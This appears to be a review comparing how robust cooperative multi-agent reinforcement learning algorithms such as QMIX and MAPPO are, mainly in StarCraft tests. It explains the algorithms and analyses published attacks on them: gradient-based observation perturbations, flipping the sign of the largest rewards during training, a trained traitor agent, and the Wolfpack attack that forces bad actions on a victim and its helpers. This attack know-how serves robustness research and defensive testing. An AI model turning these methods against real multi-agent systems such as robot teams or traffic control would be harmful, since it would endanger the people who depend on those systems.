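# Comparing the robustness of cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning algorithms

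## Cooperative teams, the two algorithm families and the ways to attack them

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning (cooperative MARL) trains several agents by trial and error to maximise one shared reward. Each agent controls one member of a team, such as a robot in a swarm, a signal in a road network or a unit in a video game. Training mostly happens in simulation, where sensors are accurate and teammates act as intended. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) points out that policies tuned under those conditions often do badly when observations are wrong, agents take unintended actions or the environment changes. Robustness is how well a trained team performs during a disturbance.

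Most of the widely used algorithms belong to one of two families. Value decomposition learns a score for every action of every agent, and each agent then takes its highest-scoring action. Multi-agent policy gradients adjust each agent's behaviour directly, using a second network to estimate how good the results are. Because the families differ in what they learn and how their agents choose actions, one may be more fragile than the other, which would matter when choosing an algorithm for a team that will face faults or opponents.

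### The formal model

Researchers usually model a cooperative team as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give it the following parts:

- a set of $n$ agents;
- a set of states, each a full description of the environment at one moment;
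- a set of actions for each agent (the choices of all agents at one time step form a joint action);
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the joint action;
- a reward function, which returns one number for the whole team;
- a set of observations, and an observation function that fixes what each agent receives in each state;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

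At each time step every agent receives its own observation and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and the team receives its reward. An agent's policy is the rule that turns its history of observations and actions into the next action, or into probabilities over the possible actions. The team's goal is the highest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$

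This set-up creates two difficulties. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, so eight agents with ten actions each have 100 million joint actions. And since the reward belongs to the team, the reward alone doesn't reveal whether a particular agent's action helped. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017), which introduced VDN, reports unsatisfactory results for the two obvious approaches, a single central learner and separate agents that each learn from the team reward.

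The usual compromise is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the algorithm has access to the full state and every agent's history. Afterwards, each agent acts only on its own history. All six algorithms below work this way. Some of their networks are used only during training, so an attack on a trained team cannot target them.

### Value decomposition: VDN, QMIX and QPLEX

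The value of an action, written $Q$, is the return a team can expect if it takes that action now and acts well afterwards. Q-learning improves its estimates by moving them towards a target, which is the reward just received plus $\gamma$ times the highest estimated value in the next situation. For a team, finding that highest value would mean searching through all the joint actions. Value decomposition avoids the search by building the team value, $Q_{tot}$, from one value function per agent. This works only if the joint action has the highest team value when every agent picks the action with its own highest value, a condition known as the individual-global-max principle. *QPLEX* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2020) is designed around this principle.

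VDN (value decomposition networks) meets the condition by simple addition:

$$Q_{tot}(a_1, \dots, a_n) = Q_1(a_1) + \dots + Q_n(a_n)$$

Each $Q_i$ depends only on what agent $i$ has observed and done. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) explains that after training, each agent keeps its own network and needs nothing else to act.

Many tasks do not fit a sum. Rashid and colleagues use a small game in which two agents each choose A or B, with these team values:

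| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 0 | 1 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | 1 | 8 |

To match the first three entries, VDN would need $Q_1(A)+Q_2(A)=0$, $Q_1(A)+Q_2(B)=1$ and $Q_1(B)+Q_2(A)=1$. Adding the last two equations and subtracting the first gives $Q_1(B)+Q_2(B)=2$, but the table has 8, so no set of individual values fits all four entries. The sums with the smallest squared error are −1.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 6.5. In Rashid and colleagues' experiment, VDN learned −1.87, 2.31, 2.33 and 6.51.

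VDN's agents would still both play B in this game, which is correct. But in the experiment, agent 1 first had to choose between this game and another that always gave a reward of 7. VDN estimated the value of this game at only about 6.5, so its team chose the other one and received 7. QMIX learned the table exactly, so its team chose this game and received 8.

QMIX replaces the sum with a mixing network, a small neural network that takes in the agents' values and outputs the team value. The only restriction is that the team value must never fall when one agent's value rises:

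$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i$$

QMIX keeps the weights of its mixing network non-negative, so the team's joint value never falls when one agent's value rises. This is enough to satisfy the individual-global-max principle. Separate networks compute the weights from the full state, so how much each agent's value counts can change with the situation. After training, the agents can act without the mixing network.

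The restriction still excludes some tasks. If the 0 in the table were a 2, agent 1's best action would be A when its partner plays A (2 against 1) but B when its partner plays B (8 against 1). A monotonic mixer requires one ranking of agent 1's actions that holds whatever the partner does, and this game has no such ranking. QMIX still finds the best joint action in this game, but it gets some of the other values wrong.

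VDN does not always find the best joint action. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) analyses two agents that each look after one broken component of a system that runs as long as either component works. Suppose the repairs cost 1 and 2 and a system failure costs 10. The best plan is to make only the cheaper repair. VDN's closest fit to the payoff table gives repair the higher value for both agents, so both repair and the team pays 3 instead of 1. No monotonic mixer can reproduce the table either.

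QPLEX removes the restriction and keeps the principle. It splits each agent's value into two pieces: the value of the agent's best action, and an advantage, which is zero for the best action and negative (or zero) for the rest. The team value is the sum of the best-action values plus a weighted sum of the advantages:

$$Q_{tot} = \sum_i V_i + \sum_i \lambda_i A_i, \qquad \lambda_i > 0$$

QPLEX gets its extra freedom from the weights $\lambda_i$, which may depend on the whole joint action. In the table with the 2 in its corner, the best joint action is B and B, which is worth 8. Suppose each agent has an advantage of −1 for A and 0 for B. When both play A, weights of 3 and 3 lower the team value to 2. When only one plays A, a weight of 7 for that agent lowers it to 1, so all four entries fit. Wang and colleagues prove that QPLEX can represent every value function that satisfies the individual-global-max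 principle. At execution the weights are not used, and each QPLEX agent takes the action with the highest value under its own value function, as a VDN or QMIX agent does.

### Policy gradients: MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO

A policy-gradient algorithm trains the policy directly, adjusting the parameters of an agent's network so that actions with good results become more likely. It judges results with a critic, a network that estimates how good a state or an action is and is used only during training. The critic can take in the full state and does not have to split the team value by agent, although some later methods combine the two families by putting a QMIX-style mixer inside the critic.

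MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient) gives each agent a network that outputs one definite action, normally a continuous quantity such as a force or an angle. Training adds random noise to this action so that the agent tries alternatives. Li and colleagues vary the amount of noise between 0.001 and 1. Each agent has its own critic, which also receives information about the other agents, so its input grows with the team. Like the value-decomposition algorithms, MADDPG is off-policy, meaning it stores past experience and learns from it repeatedly.

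MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation), by contrast, uses stochastic policies. The network outputs a probability for each action, and the agent draws one. MAPPO is also on-policy, so it collects fresh experience for each round of updates. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) describes a version with one policy network and one value function, where only the value function receives global information. If the agents are all of the same kind, they share parameters.

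What gives the method its stability is clipping. For each action an agent took, MAPPO computes the ratio $\rho$ of the action's new probability to its old one, and an advantage $A$, here an estimate of how much better the action was than the critic expected. It then maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)$$

If $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and a good action had a probability of 0.30, the algorithm gains nothing in that round from raising the probability above 0.33. This limits how much one lucky or misleading result can change the policy.

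Clipping restrains each agent separately, though, and the team can get worse when all the agents improve their own policies at once. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a game in which two agents each choose a number and the reward is the product. On average agent 1 plays −0.25 and agent 2 plays 0.25, so the expected reward is about −0.06. Agent 1 does better by raising its number, because agent 2's is positive on average, and agent 2 does better by lowering its number, because agent 1's is negative on average. If each moves by 1, the most the example's limit allows, the averages become 0.75 and −0.75, and the expected reward falls to about −0.56.

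HAPPO (heterogeneous-agent proximal policy optimisation), which the same paper introduces, updates the agents one after another in random order, and each update takes the earlier ones into account. In the example, agent 1 would move to 0.75, agent 2 would then move up to 1.25 in response to a positive partner, and the expected reward would rise to 0.94. Kuba and colleagues prove that an idealised form of this procedure never lowers the team's return. The practical algorithm only approximates that form, and *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (2026) reports that the correction for earlier updates becomes noisy for agents late in the order. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is a Sequence Modeling Problem* (2022) also notes that sequential updates cannot run in parallel. HAPPO's agents do not have to share parameters, which suits teams whose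 members have different jobs.

### Where an attacker can intervene

A threat model specifies what an attacker can see, what it can change and by how much. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) groups earlier attacks by which part of the decision process they alter, and the same three parts recur throughout the field.

An observation attack alters what one or more agents see, but leaves the environment and the agents' networks unchanged. An action attack replaces the action an agent chose while its observations stay accurate, which tests how well the rest of the team copes with a member that does the wrong thing. Reward poisoning corrupts the reward signal during training, so the policies are already damaged when the team is deployed. It has to happen during training because a trained team no longer uses the reward. Li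 and colleagues add a disturbance that needs no attacker, a change in the environment's own properties, such as the mass of an object.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has access to the victim's network and can calculate which small change in the input will alter the output most. A black-box attacker lacks this access but may still be able to watch the team play or train its own attacking policy by trial and error. Random noise requires no knowledge of the victim, so it is a poor test of the worst case.

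The attack budget limits the damage by capping the size of a perturbation, the number of time steps under attack or the number of agents affected. A strong attack on one agent is a different test from a weak attack on all of them. Budgets for attacks on different parts of the system, such as observations and actions, have no common unit. A shift of 0.1 in every observation and a wrong action at every tenth step could both loosely be called "10 per cent", but they need not be equally severe.

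### Why the families might break differently

The designs of the two families suggest several ways one could be more fragile than the other. These are hypotheses, and most of the effects could plausibly be small or reversed.

The two families differ most obviously in how their agents choose actions. A VDN, QMIX or QPLEX agent takes the action with the highest value, however narrow the lead. If a false observation changes its values for two actions from 5.0 and 4.9 to 4.9 and 5.0, it switches from the first action to the second. A MAPPO or HAPPO agent chooses by probability, so a shift from 52 and 48 per cent to 48 and 52 per cent barely changes its behaviour. This should make value decomposition more vulnerable to observation attacks, but the difference shrinks when training drives a stochastic policy close to certainty, as it often does. How close it gets depends partly on the entropy coefficient,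 a training setting that rewards more random policies. The difference also depends on how actions are selected during evaluation. Bhustali and colleagues let stochastic policies sample their actions, but taking the most probable action instead would make these agents switch as abruptly as value-based ones.

MADDPG is useful here because it is a policy-gradient algorithm with deterministic policies. If random action selection protects a team against false observations, MADDPG should do worse than MAPPO and HAPPO. It might do better against disturbed actions, since its agents trained with noise on their own and their teammates' actions. However, value-based agents also take occasional random actions during training, so they have also trained with some poor actions by teammates.

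Value decomposition may also reveal more to an attacker. A value network ranks all of an agent's actions by their value to the team, so a white-box attacker can look up the worst one. Lee and colleagues build on this. A policy network shows only which action the agent is least likely to take, and that action may be harmless.

The effect of using a mixing network rather than a critic is harder to predict. Neither is present at execution, so each can affect robustness only through the policies it helped to form. A QMIX agent learns one ranking of its actions and must use it whatever its teammates are doing at that moment, which could be a handicap when an attack makes a teammate behave oddly and another agent has to cover. Some evidence comes from Bhustali and colleagues, who tested teams that were not under attack on systems of four components, with one agent for each. When all four components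 had to work, VDN, QMIX and MAPPO all came close to the lowest possible cost. When any one was enough, so that agents had to leave work to each other, the best QMIX team cost about 12.5 per cent more than the near-optimal plan and the best MAPPO team about 7.4 per cent more. The same weakness might appear under attack, but that is a guess.

Vulnerability to reward poisoning may depend on whether an algorithm reuses old data rather than on whether it is value-based or policy-based. An off-policy algorithm can learn from a false reward many times while that reward stays in the replay buffer, and Q-learning then passes the error on to the values of earlier situations. MAPPO and HAPPO use each batch only briefly and limit how far it can move the policy. MADDPG is policy-based but, like QMIX, off-policy. If it turned out to be as vulnerable as QMIX, the cause would be the reuse of old data rather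 than the choice between values and policies.

### The StarCraft test and its win rate

Many of the experiments use the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, without its economy or base-building (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019, *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*). A separate agent controls each unit on the learning side, and the game's own scripted program controls the enemy. An agent can move in four directions, stop, or attack an enemy within range, except that healing units heal instead of attacking. Each agent sees only the units within a fixed radius and cannot tell a dead teammate from one outside that radius. During training, the team earns reward for damaging enemies, killing them and winning the battle.

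The measure of success is the win rate, the share of games in which the team destroys every enemy unit before time runs out. It is easy to understand but coarse. A team that loses two of its three units and still wins scores the same as a team that loses none, so an attack can do real harm without lowering the win rate.

SMAC has 14 standard maps, and older ones remain available. *SMACv2* (2022), which introduces SMAC's successor, names MAPPO and QMIX as two of the leading algorithms on SMAC, and the first study to attack both families chose the same pair. Four maps come up repeatedly in such work. *MALib* (2021) lists 3m as three Marines against three and 8m as eight against eight. On 2s3z, each side has two Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and three Zealots, which fight at close range. MMM is named after its three unit types. According to *Ensemble-MIX* (2025), Medivacs heal, Marines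 shoot at targets on the ground and in the air, and the bulkier Marauders shoot only at the ground.

These maps are easy without an attack. Yu and colleagues tuned MAPPO and QMIX with equal effort and reported median win rates over six training runs. The MAPPO column shows the better of their two variants.

| Map | Units | MAPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 3 Marines a side | 100.0% | 96.9% |
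| 8m | 8 Marines a side | 100.0% | 97.7% |
| 2s3z | 2 Stalkers and 3 Zealots a side | 100.0% | 95.3% |
| MMM | Medivacs, Marauders and Marines | 96.9% | 95.3% |

Each evaluation consisted of 32 games, so the gap on 3m is a single game. Without an attack, the two algorithms perform nearly equally well on these maps, so a large difference under attack is unlikely to come from a difference in ordinary skill. This does not hold on the harder maps. On 6h_vs_8z, where six ranged units face eight Zealots, MAPPO won 88.3 per cent of games and QMIX 9.4 per cent, so an attack could lower QMIX's win rate by at most 9.4 percentage points.

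SMAC suits some algorithms better than others. Its agents choose from a fixed list of actions, which value decomposition needs in order to compare them, while MADDPG is well suited to continuous actions. Li and colleagues wanted continuous control, so they used MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO in their experiments and left out VDN, QMIX and QPLEX.

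## MARLSafe: QMIX and MAPPO under attacks on observations, rewards and actions

*On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues, 2020) preceded the first study to attack both families. Lin and colleagues attacked a StarCraft team by altering what one of its agents saw. Such an attacker cannot easily tell how much one agent's mistake will reduce the team's reward. It also has little to alter, because a SMAC observation is a short list of numbers, whereas an image has thousands of pixels. Lin and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to train a policy that finds harmful actions, then changed the victim's observations to steer it towards them. The team's reward fell from 20, the usual maximum in SMAC, to 9.4. They tested only one algorithm, so the result doesn't show whether another would have been more robust.

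In *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022) compared QMIX and MAPPO using their testing framework, MARLSafe, which attacks the algorithms through their observations, rewards and actions. They argue that a real attacker could choose any of these routes, so an algorithm counts as robust only if it withstands all of them.

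### The three attacks

The observation attack uses the fast gradient sign method, which comes from research on image recognition. For each number in an agent's observation, the attacker works out whether raising it would raise or lower the score of the agent's preferred action. The attacker then moves every number by the same small amount in the direction that lowers that score:

$$\nu(s) = s - \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_s Q(s, a^*)\big)$$

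Here $s$ is the true observation, $\nu(s)$ is the false one, $a^*$ is the action with the highest score, $Q(s,a^*)$ is the network's output for that action, and $\epsilon$ is the size of the change. Suppose the score depends on three numbers in the observation, with slopes of 2, −1 and 0.5. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the attacker lowers the first and third numbers and raises the second, each by 0.05. The score falls by 0.05 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.175. Huang, Papernot and colleagues explain in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) that this is the most damaging change of that size if the network is linear. For a real network, it is a quick approximation.

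The attack needs white-box access. Guo and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.05. SMAC divides each observed quantity by its maximum, according to *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2025), so an enemy's apparent health or distance can be wrong by 5 per cent of the maximum. Guo and colleagues mention no limit on how many agents or time steps they attack. They only push the victim away from its best action, and the second-best action may be nearly as good. Lin and colleagues instead pick a harmful action for the victim.

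To poison the rewards, the attacker waits for each training episode to end, finds the largest $k$ per cent of its rewards and flips their sign:

$$\nu(r) = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } r \le r_{\text{thresh}} \\ -r & \text{if } r > r_{\text{thresh}} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $r_{\text{thresh}}$ separates the top $k$ per cent of rewards from the rest, and Guo and colleagues set $k$ to 10. Flipping the sign of this 10 per cent can greatly reduce a team's total because SMAC's rewards are very uneven. By default, a team earns 10 points for each kill and 200 for killing the last enemy, before SMAC scales the total. For example, an invented ten-step battle might have rewards of 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 3, 2 and 9, which add up to 20. Flipping the top reward changes the 9 to −9 and reduces the total to 2.

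For the action attack, Guo and colleagues turn one agent into a traitor. They freeze its teammates' policies and train the traitor to maximise $\sum_k \gamma^k r'_{t+k}$, where $r'$ is the team's reward with its sign reversed. The traitor is rewarded when its own side takes damage or loses units and penalised when the enemy does. It learns with a deep recurrent Q-network, a value-based method with a memory of earlier observations, and receives only the observations an ordinary agent in its place would. The attack is black-box with respect to the rest of the team, but it requires full control of one agent.

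### Maps, settings and results

Guo and colleagues used two maps. In 2s3z, the traitor is a Stalker. They made the other map, 11m, by adding a Marine to the ten-Marine side of a standard map, 10m_vs_11m, so that each side has eleven. The game's built-in AI controlled the enemy at its hardest setting.

MARLSafe uses the learning algorithm settings from EPyMARL, the code library that Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues released with *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020). In that study, MAPPO trained on SMAC for 40 million time steps and QMIX for 4 million, because MAPPO cannot keep reusing old data. After training, MAPPO agents still sampled their actions, and QMIX agents occasionally took a random one.

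Each result in the table below comes from 32 games.

| Attack | Map | QMIX win rate | MAPPO win rate | QMIX team reward | MAPPO team reward | QMIX kills per game | MAPPO kills per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2s3z | 96.88% | 100.00% | 19.74 | 20.00 | 4.94 | 5.00 |
| None | 11m | 100.00% | 100.00% | 20.00 | 20.00 | 11.00 | 11.00 |
| Observations | 2s3z | 9.38% | 65.62% | 11.85 | 17.91 | 1.69 | 4.25 |
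| Observations | 11m | 0.00% | 31.25% | 9.76 | 14.62 | 5.53 | 8.66 |
| Rewards | 2s3z | 0.00% | 0.00% | 5.32 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Rewards | 11m | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00 | 5.89 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Traitor | 2s3z | 0.00% | 0.00% | 10.07 | 11.59 | 1.34 | 2.13 |
| Traitor | 11m | 6.25% | 0.00% | 9.88 | 10.53 | 4.81 | 6.31 |

Both algorithms won almost every game before the attacks. This matters because attack results mean little for an agent that has not learned its task. In *RoAd-RL* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on single agents, some attacks appeared to improve the performance of PPO, the single-agent algorithm behind MAPPO, on a lunar-landing task. The agent had barely learned the task, so attacks could not lower its performance much, and the disturbance sometimes helped by accident.

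### How solid is MAPPO's lead under the observation attack?

QMIX and MAPPO differed most when Guo and colleagues falsified the observations. On the 2s3z map, QMIX won 3 games out of 32 and MAPPO won 21. On 11m, QMIX won none and MAPPO won 10. MAPPO also earned more reward and killed more enemies on both maps.

In their summary, Guo and colleagues write that the attack cut the win rates of QMIX and MAPPO from 100 per cent to "lower than 15%", but only QMIX fell that far. In the abstract of the published workshop version, they conclude that all state-of-the-art algorithms have low robustness in every respect, which is a broad conclusion to draw from a test of two. Elsewhere in the paper they describe MAPPO as more robust than QMIX under this attack, and the table supports this.

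Luck in the 32 games can hardly explain the gap. If the two teams were equally good, the probability of the wins splitting at least this unevenly would be about 0.000005 for 2s3z and 0.0009 for 11m (Fisher's exact test). These particular MAPPO teams were better at playing with false observations than these QMIX teams.

It is less certain that the same holds for the algorithms, because two training runs of one algorithm can produce teams that differ greatly in how fragile they are. Guo and colleagues don't state how many teams they trained, but each result probably comes from a single trained team. Every win rate in the table is a multiple of 1/32, which is what one batch of 32 games would produce. Averaging over several teams, each with its own 32 games, would usually give other fractions.

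Other studies have found that results can differ considerably between training runs of the same method. For *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020), researchers trained PPO at least 15 times on each task and attacked every resulting agent, because performance varied so much between runs. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) reports three runs of one training method that differed only in their random seed. Their average success under attack was almost identical, at 94.6, 95.1 and 94.6 per cent, but in the worst attack condition it was 72.5, 75.8 and 84.2 per cent.

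A spread of 12 points would not close MAPPO's 56-point lead on 2s3z, but nobody has measured the spread for these teams. The result on 11m adds a little evidence for MAPPO, which came out ahead again after separate training. But if there was only one run per map, the same algorithm would win on both maps half the time even if the two were equally fragile.

A stronger attack might also have hurt MAPPO more. In the 2020 experiments, a PPO agent controlling a simulated walking robot scored about 4,620 without an attack and 4,589 under an attack that used the critic from its own training. The researchers then trained a new value function for the finished policy and used it to guide the attack. With the same limit on the size of the perturbation, the score fell to 914. MAPPO's 65.62 per cent is likewise a result against one quick attack, and its worst case may be much lower.

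### Why the same formula may be a different attack

The formula lowers the score of the preferred action, but the scores mean different things in the two algorithms. Only the differences between a MAPPO network's raw scores matter, because the softmax function turns them into probabilities that stay the same if every score changes by the same amount. A value network's scores estimate returns, so they also reflect how good the whole situation is, and that shared part can be very large. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) gives figures for the Atari game Seaquest, where the average situation was worth about 15 but the best action beat the second best by only about 0.04.

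Suppose a value-based agent scores "fire" at 15.04 and "retreat" at 15.00. The attacker makes the agent's health look lower, so both scores fall by 1. The attack has done what the formula requires, but the agent still fires because 14.04 is more than 14.00. Much of the perturbation changed the part of the score that both actions share, which doesn't affect the choice.

If the score for "fire" falls by 1.00 to 14.04 and the score for "retreat" falls by 0.95 to 14.05, the agent retreats. If a policy network instead has scores of 2 and 0 for the same two actions, it fires with a probability of 88.1 per cent. After the same two falls, its scores are 1.00 and −0.95, and the probability is still 87.5 per cent. But there is less reason for all of a policy network's scores to move together. If only the score for "fire" falls by 1, the probability drops to 73 per cent.

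So the formula may waste part of the perturbation on a value network, but a very small remainder is enough to change the action. We can't tell from these numbers which effect is larger for QMIX, partly because its mixing network can rescale the agents' values and the proportions may be very different from Seaquest's. The numbers do show that $\epsilon = 0.05$ is not necessarily an equally severe test for both algorithms.

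Huang and colleagues avoided part of this problem when they attacked DQN, a single-agent form of Q-learning. They first put the values through a softmax and then attacked the resulting probability of the best action. The direction of their attack follows from

$$\nabla_s \big(-\log p(a^*)\big) = \sum_a p(a)\, \nabla_s Q(s,a) - \nabla_s Q(s,a^*)$$

If a change in the observation moves every action's value by the same amount, the two terms on the right cancel, so the attacker's objective depends only on the differences between those values. A value-based agent changes its behaviour only when another action's value exceeds that of the originally best action, so a more direct attack could maximise the difference between these two values.

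Recent single-agent studies found the same difficulty. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) reports that the attack settings that most damage one algorithm often do little to another. In *RoAd-RL*, the one-step fast gradient sign method hurt DQN on the lunar-landing task more than projected gradient descent did, although projected gradient descent repeats smaller steps and is normally the stronger attack. SAC, which learns a policy, was particularly vulnerable to projected gradient descent. Guo and colleagues used only the fast gradient sign method, which may have exaggerated MAPPO's advantage.

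### Is the mixing network or the critic responsible?

Guo and colleagues argue that the difference in robustness must come from training, because the networks with which QMIX and MAPPO agents act have an identical structure. They suggest that the mixing network or the critic may play an important part.

The premise is doubtful. Papoudakis and colleagues published settings for SMAC with parameters shared between agents, in which MAPPO's networks have 64 hidden units and QMIX's have 128. The settings also rescale the rewards for QMIX but not for MAPPO. If Guo and colleagues used these settings, their QMIX and MAPPO networks had the same general design but different sizes.

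Even with identical networks, the mixing network and the critic would be only two of several possible causes of the difference in robustness. MAPPO may have trained on ten times as many time steps and so met a wider range of situations. Random action selection may also protect its agents through how they use their scores after training.

Huang and colleagues found a similar gap in single-agent games, where there are no individual values to mix and no critic shared by a team. They trained DQN and two policy-gradient algorithms, TRPO and A3C, on four Atari games, using the same network design for each algorithm. Attacks with the fast gradient sign method reduced the performance of all three, but DQN's fell more, especially on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The raw-score formula can't explain this gap, because they used the softmax version. The evidence is old and comes from images, but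 it suggests that learning values and picking the action with the highest one may be enough to make an agent fragile.

A direct test would be fairly easy because EPyMARL also includes independent Q-learning, in which each agent learns its own values with no mixing network, and independent PPO, in which each agent has its own critic. If independent Q-learning broke down as QMIX did and independent PPO held up as MAPPO did, neither the mixing network nor the centralised critic would be needed to explain the gap. Guo and colleagues did not run this comparison. Li and colleagues later tested MAPPO with noisy observations on a much larger scale, but they did not test QMIX.

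### Reward poisoning defeated both

With 10 per cent of the rewards flipped, neither algorithm won a single game on either map, so win rates cannot show which is more fragile. Team reward is also inconclusive, since QMIX earned more on 2s3z and MAPPO earned more on 11m. A weaker attack might have revealed a difference. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work in which flipping 5 per cent of the rewards was enough to ruin training, but they report results only for 10 per cent. These results therefore neither support nor undermine the idea that QMIX is more exposed because it reuses old data.

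Guo and colleagues say the poisoned teams learned to flee from the enemy because both dealing heavy damage and dying now brought a penalty. QMIX's results on 11m fit this explanation well, since it dealt no damage and lost only about 2 of its 11 Marines per game. MAPPO on 2s3z also dealt no damage, but it lost 3.72 of its 5 units.

The other two teams, by contrast, clearly fought but hardly ever killed an enemy. MAPPO on 11m lost all eleven Marines in every game and still earned a reward of 5.89. QMIX on 2s3z earned 5.32 while losing an average of 4.41 of its 5 units, and it killed 0.06 enemies per game, or two in 32 games.

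The ten-step battle above shows how a team could learn this from poisoned rewards. Winning gave a poisoned total of 2. If the team instead lets the last enemy live, the final reward is 0 rather than 9. The largest remaining reward, 3, then becomes −3, and the total is 5. The team therefore scores higher by wounding its enemies and leaving one alive than by winning. Fleeing from the start would earn nothing, which is worse than either.

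The supposed penalty for dying is also questionable, because SMAC's default reward, as Samvelyan and colleagues describe it, does not subtract points when a team's own units die. Guo and colleagues also mention that a dead agent can earn no more reward, which is a better reason for an agent to stay alive.

### Two wins against a traitor

The traitor beat both algorithms on 2s3z. On 11m, QMIX won two of its 32 games (6.25 per cent) and MAPPO won none. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that QMIX is more robust to action attacks, but two wins are weak evidence.

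Each algorithm played 32 games on 11m, and two of the 64 games ended in a win, both for QMIX. If the algorithms are equally good, the probability that both wins go to the same one is 31/63, or about 0.49, because whichever game is won first, 31 of the other 63 belong to the same algorithm. This is also the p-value of the two-sided Fisher test, so the two wins are no evidence that QMIX resists traitors better.

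The other measures favour MAPPO, which killed 6.31 enemies per game on 11m against QMIX's 4.81, and also killed more on 2s3z. Its team reward was higher on both maps. Guo and colleagues report no spread for these averages, so the differences might also be chance. Still, anyone arguing that QMIX is more robust would have to explain why MAPPO's team did more damage.

The test also combines two kinds of harm, because a traitor both misleads its teammates and leaves them a fighter short. In the replays, the traitor hid behind the team until the others were dead and then walked forward to be killed. Guo and colleagues argue that the loss of one fighter cannot explain the collapse, since ten Marines normally beat eleven on the standard map 10m_vs_11m. But teams on that map train as ten from the start, while the teams on 11m had trained with eleven fighters and suddenly had ten. Testing a traitor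 that stood still would have shown how much of the damage came from losing a fighter.

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran that comparison in *CuDA2*. They kept the original team complete and added the traitor as an extra unit that cannot attack, so six Marines and a traitor faced six enemies. The traitor can only get in the way by bumping into its teammates or moving around at the edge of their vision. They tested QMIX, VDN and MAPPO, with five runs of each experiment. All three algorithms won nearly every game before the traitor joined. The trained traitor lowered all three win rates more than a traitor that stood still or moved at random.

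Chen and colleagues present these results as curves and do not rank the algorithms. A ranking would be hard to interpret because they train each traitor with the same algorithm as the team it attacks. If QMIX teams lost more games than MAPPO teams, the reason could be that QMIX produced weaker teams or that it produced better traitors.

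## The Wolfpack study: VDN, QMIX and QPLEX under forced bad actions

Lee and colleagues studied a briefer action attack than Guo and colleagues' traitor, which controlled one agent for a whole game. Their attack, Wolfpack, forces bad actions on a team for only four or eight time steps per game. They developed it with QMIX, then repeated the main tests with VDN and QPLEX in an appendix to show that it works on those algorithms too. They don't rank the three algorithms, but their tables allow a comparison. They tested no policy-gradient method, so the comparison covers only value decomposition.

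### Three ways to force bad actions

The simplest attack picks the time steps, the agents and the replacement actions at random. It uses no information about the team, so it is the same whichever algorithm trained the agents.

EGA (evolutionary generation of attackers) comes from Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers*. At every step, the attacker decides whether to strike and which agent to hit. The victim must then take the action that its own value function rates lowest:

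$$\tilde a_i = \arg\min_a Q_i(\tau_i, a)$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the agent's history. If a Marine's action values are 12 for firing, 11 for retreating and 7 for walking forward, an attack makes it walk forward, the action with the lowest value.

The attacker uses reinforcement learning to learn when to strike and which agent to target, and its reward is the negative of the team's. It has only a few strikes per game and could easily use them all at the start, so Yuan and colleagues add a penalty that teaches it to attack sparingly. A team could learn to beat one attacker and still lose to another, so they also keep an archive of attackers with different habits, repeatedly pick damaging ones from it and train them further. A new attacker enters the archive if its choice of targets differs enough from that of the most similar attacker already there. Otherwise, they keep only one of the two.

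Wolfpack attacks one randomly chosen agent, then spends the next three steps attacking the teammates that come to its aid. Lee and colleagues describe a battle on the MMM map in which the attack began at step 6. From step 7 to step 9, Wolfpack struck the Medivac trying to heal the first victim, a unit moving to shield it, and two units firing at the enemies attacking it. The first victim later died and the team lost.

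To find the likely helpers, Wolfpack calculates how far the first forced action lowers the team value:

$$\Delta Q_{tot} = Q_{tot}(s, \mathbf{a}) - Q_{tot}(s, \tilde{\mathbf{a}})$$

Here $\mathbf{a}$ is the joint action the team chose and $\tilde{\mathbf{a}}$ is the same joint action with the victim's action replaced. Wolfpack computes how a learning step based on this drop would change each teammate's action values. It then attacks the teammates whose action preferences would change most.

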